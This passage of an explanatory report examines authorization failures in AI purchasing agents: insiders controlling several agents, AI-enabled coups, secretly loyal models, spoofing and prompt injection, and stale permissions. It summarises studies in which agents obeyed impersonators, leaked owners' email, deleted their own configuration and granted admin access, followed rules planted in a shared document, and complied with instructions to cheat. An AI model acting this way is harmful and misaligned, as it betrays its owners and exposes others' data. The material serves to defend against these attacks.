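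Technical designs often leave this insider out. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tests a policy gate between an agent and the computer it acts on, and assumes that the adversary cannot alter the gate, the policy file or the log. That is reasonable in Jing's model, where the adversary is the agent, but altering the policy file is part of an administrator's job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, leaves out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed governance.

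*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) includes a principle that fits this case better, which is that those being regulated should not control the regulators. For example, the team that tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion among them. By the same principle, the administrator may draft a policy change but may not bring it into force alone, and someone else keeps the record of changes.

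### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that companies care less about keeping secrets than about preventing fraud and error in their records. One of the companies' two main defences is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task into steps and assigns them to different people.

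Clark and Wilson give the example of a purchase. One person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. If one person did all four, she could pay a fictitious company for goods that never came, and the books would still balance. When four people divide the steps, the books should match the goods in stock unless some of them conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people at random for each operation, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

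Two-person approval is narrower and applies the two-key principle to a single step. It suits changes to the supplier register. The administrator proposes the cleaning firm, and the finance director checks who owns it and what it charges before the entry takes effect.

Each measure catches frauds that the other can miss. If the cousin's firm sends no soap, the person who records deliveries will notice, even if the finance director approved the firm too quickly. If it sends the soap at double the price, the delivery record will match the invoice, and only someone who compares prices will notice. Clark and Wilson also barred whoever certifies a transaction procedure from carrying it out, but this would not stop the administrator, because he profits from orders the clerk places.

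Both measures take time, and a firm with three office staff cannot assign four steps to four different people. It might ask its outside accountant to approve changes to the register. It is tempting for such a firm to fill the missing roles with AI agents.

### When one person controls several agents

Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends using more than one agent where compliance rules apply, for example, one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. According to an industry analysis that Jing also cites, the weak point is that agents can route approvals through one another. When they do, the requester in practice approves her own request, even though the two roles are formally separate.

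Suppose the head of purchasing sets up an approval agent to stand in for the manager while he is on holiday. The agent has its own name and credential, so the enforcement point treats it and the purchasing agent as two parties, and the log records a proposal from one and an approval from the other. But the head of purchasing wrote the instructions for both. If she tells the purchasing agent to order a 9,000-euro coffee machine from a friend and tells the approval agent to accept orders for kitchen equipment, no second person has considered the order. Two-person approval works among people because each can refuse for their own reasons. Agents controlled by one person lack that independence, whether there are two of them or four performing Clark and Wilson's four steps.

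The approval agent can catch the user's mistakes, but it can't stop her from doing what she intends. For example, it might catch an order for 90 coffee machines when she meant 9, particularly if it runs on a different model.

To restore the protection, the company has to count controllers instead of agents. For each agent, it should record who can rewrite its instructions, replace its model or issue its credentials. The enforcement point should accept an approval only when nobody controls both the agent that proposed the order and the one that approved it. The delegation graph shows who granted an agent its authority, but not necessarily who can rewrite its instructions. To test the rule, the company can have one tester control both agents in a copy of the system. The enforcement point must refuse that approval and accept one from an agent that a different person controls.

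A formal analysis can also miss the problem if it counts agents rather than their controllers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats a single agent that gates itself as a separation-of-duties concern and reports it separately from collusion, which it defines as requiring at least two distinct agents. The head of purchasing's pair would fall under collusion in that scheme, although for the company it is equivalent to one agent that approves itself. An analyst can correct for this by treating all agents with a common controller as one before applying the check.

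Reid and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem, known as a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many agents. They propose binding each agent to an accountable human. Within one company, this mostly requires record-keeping, because the company governs every agent. It is harder when a supplier's agents also take part, because the purchasing company can't inspect who controls them and depends on shared rules for identifying them. Such rules may not exist on the open internet.

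### The leader whom nobody can refuse

A managing director wants his company to pay 200,000 euros to a consulting firm he secretly owns, for advice the company will never receive. With human staff, he needs an administrator to register the firm, a manager to approve the payments, and a bookkeeper to record them. He can dismiss any of them, but before he asks, he has to consider that each might refuse, resign or call the bank. If AI agents do all three jobs under instructions he can change, he can get the payments made without asking another person.

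A complete log would not stop the managing director either. Surapani and colleagues ask for a trail that leads to a named person, and in this case it would correctly lead to him. However, it protects the company only if someone who does not report to him reads it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the same argument about whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone trying to seize power, or to keep it unlawfully, has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and their ability to refuse has restrained leaders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do these people's work and obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader would no longer need that cooperation. The paper also warns that a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful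 systems, and that some systems might be secretly loyal to one person.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which someone who already leads the government removes the checks on his own power. The managing director resembles the leader in an executive coup because he begins with authority that everyone accepts and is at first subject to real constraints.

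### Is the danger realistic?

No government runs its army, police or civil service with AI agents, and replacing soldiers would take reliable physical machines as well as good software. These are strong objections to the risk of a national coup today, and the paper's argument depends on systems much more capable than those of 2025. The objections are weaker for a purchasing department, where the managing director has to replace only three people who work at screens.

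The agents might also refuse. Developers can train models to turn down fraud, and Davidson and his co-authors want them to train models to refuse to help with coups. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues give some reason to doubt this safeguard, since machine agents complied with instructions to cheat far more often than human agents did. Newer models may behave better, but refusal restrains a leader only if he can't switch to a model that complies. In a supplementary study, participants who could pick an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

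A stronger objection is that courts, legislatures, boards, banks and auditors don't work for the leader, so replacing his own staff doesn't remove them. This is right, and a safeguard held by one of these bodies can still work when the managing director is the adversary. For example, the company's bank can require a board member's signature on payments above 50,000 euros and accept changes to that rule only from the whole board. The managing director can't dismiss the bank's staff or rewrite its software. The limit should apply to the total paid to each recipient over a year, or he could pay his own firm in small instalments. The board member also has to sign in person, because if an AI agent under the managing director's control signed for her, he could approve the payments himself.

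Auditors and courts often learn of a fraud because a bookkeeper talks, and a company run by agents has fewer people who could. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, since the instructions are in writing. Which effect is larger depends mainly on who keeps the log of those instructions. A managing director who commits fraud through agents may be easier to catch than one with human accomplices if a copy of the log goes automatically to the board's auditor. If he can delete the log, he leaves neither witnesses nor records.

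### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. Suppose the purchasing agent's model favours one supplier whenever two offers are close. Every order stays within the limit, and the agent's reasons sound sensible. The provenance graph shows nothing unusual because the preference came from the model's training, not from an email or a document. The clerk, the administrator and the managing director may all be honest, and the insider may work for the firm that developed the model.

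Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI developers that use their own models to build the next ones, because a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. This would require a model that could do much of the development work without its developers noticing, so it is a more distant danger than a biased purchasing agent. But narrow secret loyalties are already hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a deliberately built example that auditors missed when they could examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

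The developer is therefore responsible for the main defences. It can keep tamper-proof records of its training data and require two people to approve any replacement of the model that customers use. The purchasing company can do neither, but it can look for the effects by giving a sample of the same requests and offers to another developer's model. A person can then investigate any supplier that the company's own agent chooses much more often than the other model does.

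## How can someone falsely claim authority?

The clerk, the administrator and the managing director misuse authority they really have. Someone with no authority over the purchasing system must first make a request look as if it came from a person who has some. This is authority spoofing, which means making a person, message or program appear to have authority it lacks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents, lists spoofing separately from cases in which an agent exceeds the authority its owner delegated, for example by overspending its budget. The two problems need different remedies, because a spending limit can stop an agent from overspending but doesn't establish who asked for the order.

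### What the system mistakes for proof

A system that receives a request has to take something as proof of authority. Spoofing works when someone can supply that proof without having the authority. It takes four main forms:

| Form | In the purchasing system | What the system wrongly accepts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's credentials | A former colleague logs in with the clerk's password and orders a laptop | Knowledge of the password |
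| Bare assertion | A stranger writes to the agent that he is the managing director and needs an urgent payment | A name, a title or a confident tone |
| Planted text | A supplier's email contains a line that names a new bank account | The presence of the line among the things the agent reads |
| A forged or transferred delegation token | A stranger's program presents the purchasing agent's token to the payment service | Possession of the token, or whatever is written in it |

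A delegation token is a digital record of what an agent may do and for whom. The agent presents this token to a service instead of the person's password.

A correct password proves only that somebody knows it. A voice or face is harder to pass on to someone else, but checks on these can fail too. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of threats to networks of agents, warns that attackers can use AI-generated content to imitate an agent's human owner. It also describes audio that people hear as noise but that an agent recognises as the owner's voice. If the purchasing agent took spoken orders, someone might use such audio to place an order in a full office without anybody noticing.

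Someone can falsely claim authority just by asserting it, without knowing a secret such as a password. A language model that reads "I am the managing director and this is urgent" may act on it, whereas an ordinary order form has no field for such a claim and would process the order the same way if it did.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied how agents behave when they must work out for themselves whom to obey. They ran six agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, access to a Discord server, lasting memory, and its own virtual machine on which it could run commands. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The team placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, so little besides the model's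 own judgement could stop a bad request.

A researcher asked two Claude agents that belonged to someone else to run commands and to create, list and transfer files. The agents did most of what was asked, although their owner was not involved and had nothing to gain. Another agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Few of these requests involved a false identity, because the agents rarely asked for proof of identity.

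The agents refused some requests that looked suspicious. One agent refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but later forwarded them the whole email, including the number and bank and medical details. It seems to have responded to how harmful each request looked, when the relevant fact was that this person had no right to read the owner's mail.

Another researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel where he had already made suspicious requests, the agent noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of those requests and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files on his instructions and gave him administrative access. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the same owner got the agent to email an invented accusation against a named person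 to its entire mailing list.

Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can compare it with the requester's ID in every channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes requests by email needs some other proof of identity there. It also leaves the comparison to the model. A program outside the model could make the same comparison every time, whatever the requester wrote.

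One agent kept a link in its memory to a shared document of rules for the chat server. A non-owner could edit the document, and when he added new rules, the agent followed them, removing members from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. He did not have to pose as the owner, because the agent already treated the document as a source of instructions.

Some attacks failed. An agent dismissed made-up administrator tags and configuration commands in more than 14 variations, and several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study shows that such attacks can succeed, but it was not designed to measure how often. The software was at an early stage, and its agents had more freedom than a careful company would allow. A purchasing team can use the cases as a list of tests.

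### The Meta support assistant

A much larger failure occurred in a commercial product in 2026. Meta had built an AI-assisted support tool to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the tool sent password reset links to email addresses that had no connection with the accounts. Outsiders used the links to take over accounts.

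Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports, from Meta's filing in Maine, that the breach affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), citing internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times, reports that roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, and that intruders breached 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The two totals are compatible if the filing counts only accounts that intruders entered. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* lists the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora among the reported victims.

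Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. That seems right, because the attackers approached the assistant directly and claimed, without proof, that other people's accounts were theirs. They did not hide text in something the assistant was reading for another user.

News reports mostly described hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to compare the requester's email address with the one on file. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but it promised to fix that comparison, which fits its explanation. In either version, the assistant could start a reset for anyone who asked, so the accounts' security depended on a check elsewhere that did not work. A more suspicious chatbot might have turned away some attackers, but a working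 comparison would have rejected every address that did not match, however convincing the request.

The intruders could not log in to accounts whose holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, because the support tool could not override this check. If the purchasing company let an assistant change suppliers' bank details on request, it would need a similar proof that the assistant could neither supply nor waive.

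### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

A stranger can redirect a supplier payment by email without claiming to be anyone. If the agent follows an instruction in the email, it acts with the clerk's authority, which is why Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as an authorisation failure. The model misread the email, but the payment went to the wrong account because nothing checked whether whoever wrote the instruction was entitled to choose the account.

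Many defences try to make the model better at recognising injected instructions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Conflux* that such defences cannot guarantee safety. To follow their proof, suppose the sentence "The paper supplier has a new account" appears once in a note from the administrator and once in a stranger's email, and everything else the model sees is identical. A fixed rule that considers only what the model sees must give the same answer both times, so it either pays the stranger or blocks the administrator. The rule has no record of who wrote the sentence, so the system has to keep one outside the model.

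This argument is about guarantees against the worst case. A well-trained model may still refuse most attacks, as the agents did with the made-up administrator tags, so that fewer reach the enforcement point. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that an outside check has limits. If the clerk is permitted to order either paper or toner, no one can tell from her permissions which one she wants. The company therefore needs the model to choose the order and the enforcement point to allow or block it.

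### A test for escalated privilege

Conflux is a design for such an enforcement point. Under the definition it is built on, an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it at the moment the system carries it out.

The system allows an action only if it can identify everyone who influenced the action and all of them have permission to take it. An agent's authority is therefore limited to the permissions shared by everyone whose information has reached it so far. Each new influence can shrink that authority but never expand it.

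In the purchasing system, only the clerk and the manager have permission to place orders. The test then gives these results:

| Proposed order | Who influenced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper for 300 euros, with the supplier and price named by the clerk | The clerk | Allow |
| Paper for 4,800 euros, to an account named in a stranger's email | The clerk and the stranger | Refuse, because the stranger may not place orders |
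| Paper for 300 euros, at a price quoted in a registered supplier's email | The clerk and the supplier | Refuse, because the supplier may not place orders |

Like the provenance check, the test doesn't depend on recognising the email as an attack, since the stranger has no permission whatever he wrote.

The last row shows a serious drawback, because the company wants to use suppliers' prices. To allow that order, the company would have to list registered suppliers as permitted to place orders, which sounds alarming. Conflux adds separate checks on details such as the recipient, and the company could use these to let a supplier influence the price but not the account number. The account register causes a similar problem if the agent reads it, because the administrator wrote it and should not be able to place orders. This is another reason for the enforcement point to add the account number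 itself.

Influence also accumulates, so if the sub-agent summarises ten emails, the summary and every later order in the same task carry the names of all ten senders. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning what the agent reads and when. For example, the agent can place the clerk's fully specified order before opening the mailbox, or a separate branch of the task can handle the mail. Planning can't help when an order actually depends on an email from someone without permission.

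### What the test leaves open

The definition covers everyone who actually influenced an action, but a system can only check its records. Nobody can reliably tell from a language model's internals which email changed its choice. Conflux therefore treats the recorded author of everything the model receives during the task as an influence on the action. The proof that Conflux prevents escalation assumes those records are complete.

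Authorship records can be incomplete in ordinary ways. If the clerk copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into her request and the system records her as the only author, the order passes with no record of the stranger. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt rule this out by assuming that any new document keeps its sources' authors on record. They also describe a gateway that forwards a trusted person's message and holds back a conflicting one from somebody else. In the purchasing case, whoever controls the mail filter could let through a supplier's old price list and block the correction. The record would correctly name the supplier but omit the person controlling the filter.

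The test also assumes that the system has identified people correctly. If a former colleague logs in with the clerk's password, the record shows that the clerk influenced the order, and the clerk has permission. The same happens when the system accepts a false statement of identity or a stolen token. So the test works only against planted text, and only if the company has already solved the other three forms of spoofing.

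Permission for a kind of action also does not make every instance of it safe. The clerk who orders a laptop for her son passes the check, because she is the only influence on the order and she is allowed to place orders. Two authorised people who conspire would also pass.

The proof needs four conditions besides complete records. Every action must go through the check, the software must apply the rule correctly, the action carried out must be the one that passed the check under current permissions, and the list of influences must be known and not empty. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt examined only simplified models of the design, up to fixed limits, and in their runs on AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tasks, the agents only read information. They don't claim that agents remain useful under the design, so a company would have to measure how many legitimate orders it blocks.

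### Binding a token to its holder

When the purchasing agent presents a delegation token to the payment service, the service has to decide whether the token is genuine and whether the right program is presenting it. Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, point out that ordinary tokens can be transferred and replayed, so someone who copies one can use it, perhaps repeatedly. They describe three threats. An attacker may alter a token, for instance by changing a limit of 5,000 euros to 50,000. The attacker may also invent a user or agent and present a token in its name, or take a token that a real user issued and apply it to a different agent or task.

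A digital signature reveals any change to a token, and a service that trusts only known signers can reject invented tokens. Neither check helps when the wrong party holds a genuine token, because its signature is still valid.

Token binding is a defence against the use of copied tokens. The usual method ties the token to a secret key that only the intended agent holds. The agent uses the key to produce a new proof for each request, so a copy of the token does not work without the key. Binding fails if the attacker takes over the agent or the machine that stores the key.

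Benjamin and colleagues also bind the token to the person who delegated. In their system, BIND, the user sees which agent is requesting authority and for what. Software encrypts the agent's identity and scope and encodes them as a string of bits, *A*, with enough redundancy to correct errors later. A camera takes a fresh image of the user's face, and the software converts it to another string of the same length, *B*. It then combines the two strings using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. The result, *S* = *A* ⊕ *B*, is the core of the delegation token.

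When the agent presents the token, an identity service combines *S* with its own stored record of the user's face, *B′*. This gives *A* ⊕ (*B* ⊕ *B′*), which is *A* with errors only where the two face records differ. If both records come from the same person, there are few enough errors for the software to correct them and recover the agent's identity and scope. If they come from different people, there are too many errors to correct, and the result is meaningless. A stolen token therefore still contains the purchasing agent's identity and the clerk's limits, and the service can refuse it from any other program, provided it can tell which program is presenting it.

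In the best setting, the system accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones on a set of face images. A company would have to plan for the roughly one in 25 genuine delegations that fail. BIND also slows down agents that create sub-agents during a task, since each new sub-agent requires another check of the user's face. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this check only for critical tasks.

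### Why a genuine login does not prove intent

The face check in BIND is evidence that the clerk took part when the token was made. When the agent uses the token, the identity service compares it with a stored record, so the clerk doesn't have to be present for the order or know about it.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) want each agent to have its own identity instead of posing as its user, so that the purchasing log would show the agent acting for the clerk. They also object that a token's contents stay fixed once a service has issued it. In their design, a delegation works like a contract whose conditions the system checks at every request. For example, an employee may let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. The system can then verify that the employee authorized the agent and that her conditions hold at the time of the request.

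Proof of identity doesn't show that the user wanted a particular order. Suppose a clerk logs in with her fingerprint and asks for "the usual paper". The agent holds a valid token, bound to its own key, and orders forty boxes when she meant four. Every identity check correctly passes. The clerk authorised a class of orders, and the agent later picked one of them. If the agent has read a hostile email, it can use the same login and token to place an order she would never have considered.

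The system needs evidence that the user meant to place a particular order, and the simplest way to get it is to show her the recipient, amount and delivery address and ask her to confirm them. The enforcement point should take these details from the order itself, because the agent's summary could repeat the mistake or planted text that led to the order. If the system asked about every order, she would soon click without reading, so the company should reserve confirmation for new recipients, unusual amounts and orders that are hard to reverse.

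Her confirmation must also apply only to what she saw. Conflux has a mechanism that a company could adapt for this. When the system permits an action, it issues a certificate tied to the exact action, everyone who influenced it and the policy in force, then checks the certificate again just before execution. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt warn that this offers no protection if an attacker controls the program that executes the action. The purchasing team can test the ordinary case in a copy of its system by confirming an order for 300 euros and then changing the amount to 3,000. The enforcement point must refuse the changed order, even though the login, token and confirmation are all genuine, and allow the original.

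## What goes wrong when permissions or rules are out of date?

A stale policy is a permission, approval or rule that a system still applies after the facts that justified it have changed. For example, a clerk who moves out of purchasing loses the right to place orders, but she can still log in properly and confirm one for 300 euros if the enforcement point still uses her old permission. A stale policy can do harm without anyone stealing a password or forging a token, and often without anyone intending harm.

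Staleness takes four forms:

| Form | In the purchasing system | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A revoked permission that the system still honours | The administrator removes the clerk's right to order, and her agent goes on ordering | The permission |
| An approval reused after its purpose has ended | The manager lets the agent pay a caterer for the summer party, and the agent pays the same caterer again in October | The purpose |
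| An action approved against facts that have since changed | The manager approves 20 chairs for a new office, the company cancels the lease, and the queued order goes out the next morning | The facts |
| A written policy that no longer fits the agent | The policy lets the agent "contact suppliers", and an update lets its messaging tool accept contracts | The agent's tools or model |

These two failures need different remedies. Nobody revoked the caterer's approval, so even instant revocation would not have stopped the October payment. The approval for the chairs was only a day old, so a one-week expiry would not have helped.

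### The gap between the check and the action

Programmers call the underlying flaw "time of check to time of use". A program checks that it may do something, the situation changes, and the program then acts on the old check. The gap often lasts a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can last for days with an agent, because an order may wait for the manager or a scheduled job may run long after the clerk set it up.

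Systems usually check authority when they issue a credential or open a session, but the agent acts later. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, argues that a person who loses her authority halfway through a job stops, whereas an agent with nobody to ask carries on. People may not always stop, but someone who had changed departments would at least know that she had.

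The order of events matters as well as the delay. Google's 2019 paper on Zanzibar, the system that controls who may open what in services such as Google Drive, describes a "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks a colleague to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, he can read text added after he lost access. In the purchasing system, a dropped supplier's agent could similarly still read a shared folder, including price requests that the clerk adds after the contract ends.

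Zanzibar addresses this problem by storing a token with each version of the content. The token records a time, and any later check must use a permission list at least that recent. Servers can therefore still use slightly old copies of the list, which is faster, as long as those copies are no older than the version of the content they protect.

### How many actions get through after a revocation

A simple formula gives the worst case:

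actions after revocation = action rate × (propagation delay + cache lifetime)

The propagation delay is the time a revocation takes to reach the place where the enforcement point looks up permissions. The cache lifetime is how long the enforcement point may reuse an answer before it looks again. A revoked permission can keep working for up to the sum of the two, because the enforcement point might look just before the revocation arrives and then reuse the old answer for the whole cache lifetime.

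If an agent makes two calls a second, revocation is delayed by two minutes and cached permissions last eight minutes, the agent can make 2 × (120 + 480) = 1,200 calls after the administrator revokes its permission, while a clerk who places an order every ten minutes would place one. These figures are invented but plausible.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for different designs. If a system checks a permission each time the agent uses it, the bound is the action rate times the sum of the network delay and the checking delay. If a credential instead expires after a fixed time, the bound is the action rate times that lifetime. The formula above combines a delay with a lifetime, for a system that has both.

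The same paper also proposes limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, after which the agent has to obtain a new one. An agent that has lost its permission can then perform only the operations left on its credential, however fast it works. None of the 120 experimental runs exceeded the limit. Slowing the agent down would be weaker protection, because a slow agent with a working credential can carry on indefinitely.

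Here is what each change would do to the invented example:

| Change | Calculation | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (120 + 480) | 1,200 |
| The revocation arrives in 5 seconds | 2 × (5 + 480) | 970 |
| The cache lasts 30 seconds | 2 × (120 + 30) | 300 |
| Both | 2 × (5 + 30) | 70 |
| Each credential works for 50 calls | Fixed limit | 50 |

Faster notice helps little when the cache lasts a long time. The limit on uses works best in this case, but it restricts the number of calls rather than the amount lost. Fifty orders of 4,900 euros each would cost the company 245,000 euros, so a credential for placing orders should allow far fewer uses than one for reading email.

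No setting reliably prevents every action under an outdated permission. As Bucci and colleagues point out, a request and a revocation can be under way at the same moment, and the request may arrive first. A designer can require the enforcement point to check the current permission before it acts, and to refuse the request if it cannot get an answer. Bucci and colleagues allow exceptions, such as emergency access, where a refusal could do more harm than an outdated permission, but the designer has to justify each one in advance.

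### When an agent remembers what the company revoked

The formula assumes that the revocation eventually reaches every copy of the permission. An agent's memory may hold a copy that nobody updates.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests whether agents act on revoked records from memory systems, the software that stores facts for an agent between tasks. Two of these systems, Graphiti and a version of mem0, marked a record as revoked but still returned it to the agent. Agents then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models and from zero to 94% across scenarios. When a filter in the store withheld revoked records, no agent took the unsafe action in another 1,620 trials.

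That result favours fixing the store over relying on a more careful model. However, the filter can only act on a revocation that was recorded, and in some tests other memory systems never recorded it. The purchasing company is further protected if its enforcement point accepts permissions only from the company's own records, never from the agent's notes. A note such as "the manager approved direct payments to this supplier" would then not be enough to authorise a payment.

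*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness across a much wider literature of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. The works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them while the agent runs, let them expire, or audit whether an action relied on authority that was current at the time. While 269 of the works dealt with retrieving stored information, only 27 offered any way to roll back its effects. The works are mostly academic, so commercial products may do better. Still, a company that buys an agent with a screen for granting permissions should ask to see what happens when someone withdraws one.

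### Approvals that outlive their purpose

Suppose the company cancels a plan to refit its canteen but nobody tells the agent. Its credential renews every night without any check that the job should continue, so it goes on ordering tiles. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for cases where a valid credential continues to authorise actions after their purpose has ended. They hold that authority should end when its justification does, and they treat an expiry date as a practical way to limit the damage when nobody notices that the justification has ended.

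Attackers can also exploit old approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that retained approvals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points in controlled tests.

The obvious remedy is to have each permission expire when its task ends. The manager's approval for the summer party would name the event, the caterer and the amount, and the system would close it once the agent had paid the invoice. Whoever cancels the canteen refit would have to close that task in the purchasing system, or the enforcement point would have no record of the change. People forget to close tasks, so a fixed expiry date is still useful as a backstop.

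Scheduled jobs are hard to handle because they have no natural end. If the clerk tells the agent to reorder paper on the first Monday of each month, the system should check her authority every time the job runs. Ding and colleagues found that the few existing benchmarks for such jobs test whether an agent remembers to act, but not whether it is still allowed to.

A crash can also allow an agent to reuse an approval. Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice, crashes, and restarts from a copy saved before the payment. It may write a slightly different request for the same invoice, which the payment service treats as new. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a safeguard against this for agents that change cloud infrastructure. Each approval carries a single-use number, and the broker, which enforces the approvals, reserves that number before it acts. If a crash leaves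 it unclear whether the action happened, the broker treats the approval as used and the agent has to request a new one. This is inconvenient if the payment never went through, but less harmful than paying twice.

### An approval overtaken by events

In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed how a valid approval can destroy newer work. They used DSH, a research prototype in which agents queue actions for approval. One session read a protected file and queued a change to it. A second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. The researchers then released the first session's approval, which nobody had revoked.

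The software checked the requester, the file's location, the type of operation and the version of the permission, and all four were correct. It did not check whether the file had changed since the first session read it, so the old change overwrote the newer one.

The live evidence is thin, because only one of the eight episodes the researchers set up ended with the system carrying out an unrevoked approval on a file that had since changed. That shows the failure can happen, but not how often. A controlled test of 300 cases supports the explanation. In 160 of them, the file had changed since the approval, and the original check allowed every overwrite. A check that compared versions refused all 160 and carried out the other 140 changes, where the approval was still current or had been renewed.

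The comparison and the write have to happen as a single step. If the enforcement point confirms that a file is at version 7 and writes a moment later, another session can save version 8 in between. Databases avoid this with a conditional write, which saves the change only if the version is still 7. A payment service may not offer anything similar, in which case the purchasing company would have to lock its own record of the order while the payment goes out, and accept that a supplier could still change something on its side.

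A time limit on approvals is a poor substitute for checking whether the details have changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short limit rejects approvals because the review was careful, while a long one misses changes that happen quickly. With a ten-minute limit, a manager who spent 15 minutes reading a contract would have to start again, but if the price changed two minutes after he approved it, his approval would still be accepted.

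Most facts about the world don't have version numbers the way files do. In the chair example, the enforcement point could detect a new price or delivery address because both are in the order. It could detect the cancelled lease only if the order referred to a record of the lease and somebody had updated that record. The company therefore has to decide which facts each type of approval depends on and where the system can look them up.

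### Version numbers on authority

A company can number each version of an agent's authority. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls these versions epochs. In his example, a trading agent receives permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that treated everything in the queue as approved would send the order, but one that checks the epoch refuses it, and the agent has to request permission again under the new limit.

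Nobody edited the policy in this example, and the agent need not have changed either. Its limit might be based on tests run in a calm market, which would be a poor guide after a sudden crash. Similarly, the purchasing company might set a limit of 5,000 euros on the assumption that its mail filter works. If the filter fails, the limit could drop to 1,000 euros until the filter is repaired, and the version number would change when the limit dropped and again when it was restored.

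The broker in He and Yu's paper also compares version numbers, and it checks the current state of whatever the agent is about to change. In their example, an agent gets approval to open a firewall to part of a company's network, and the company then shuts that part down. The broker detects the difference just before the change and refuses it. It also refuses changes if it cannot reach the service that publishes revocations. These checks work only if the agent can't bypass the broker, so the cloud provider has to reject changes that don't come through it.

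The two designs differ in what makes an approval go stale. He and Yu require the policy version to match exactly, so correcting a spelling mistake in the policy could send every waiting action back for approval. Shajari changes the epoch only when the agent's actual authority changes. This disrupts fewer orders, but the system needs a reliable list of which authority depends on which evidence, and if an entry is missing, an outdated order goes through. Shajari tested the design only in trading, with a simulated broker, so it's hard to say how well an ordinary company could maintain such a list.

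Version numbers don't remove the propagation delay. If the enforcement point has not yet received the update to epoch 42, it will accept an order from epoch 41 as current. But the number is small and quick to look up, so it is practical to check it before every payment instead of caching it for eight minutes.

### When the agent changes and the policy stays the same

Hardy's compiler was safe until the company gave it an extra permission. An agent can cause the same trouble when its permission stays the same but the agent changes. In the messaging tool example, permission to "contact suppliers" covered only enquiries when the administrator wrote it. After the update, the same permission let the agent sign a contract.

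Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a permission should survive such a change. In their model, the user fixes two things in advance. One is a ceiling, *B*, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under this permission. The other is a list of changes that the permission can survive, which they call a transition envelope. At any time *t*, the agent's active authority is

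*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the authority that the system proposes for it. The agent gets only what is in both sets, so whatever the system proposes, nothing outside *B* becomes available.

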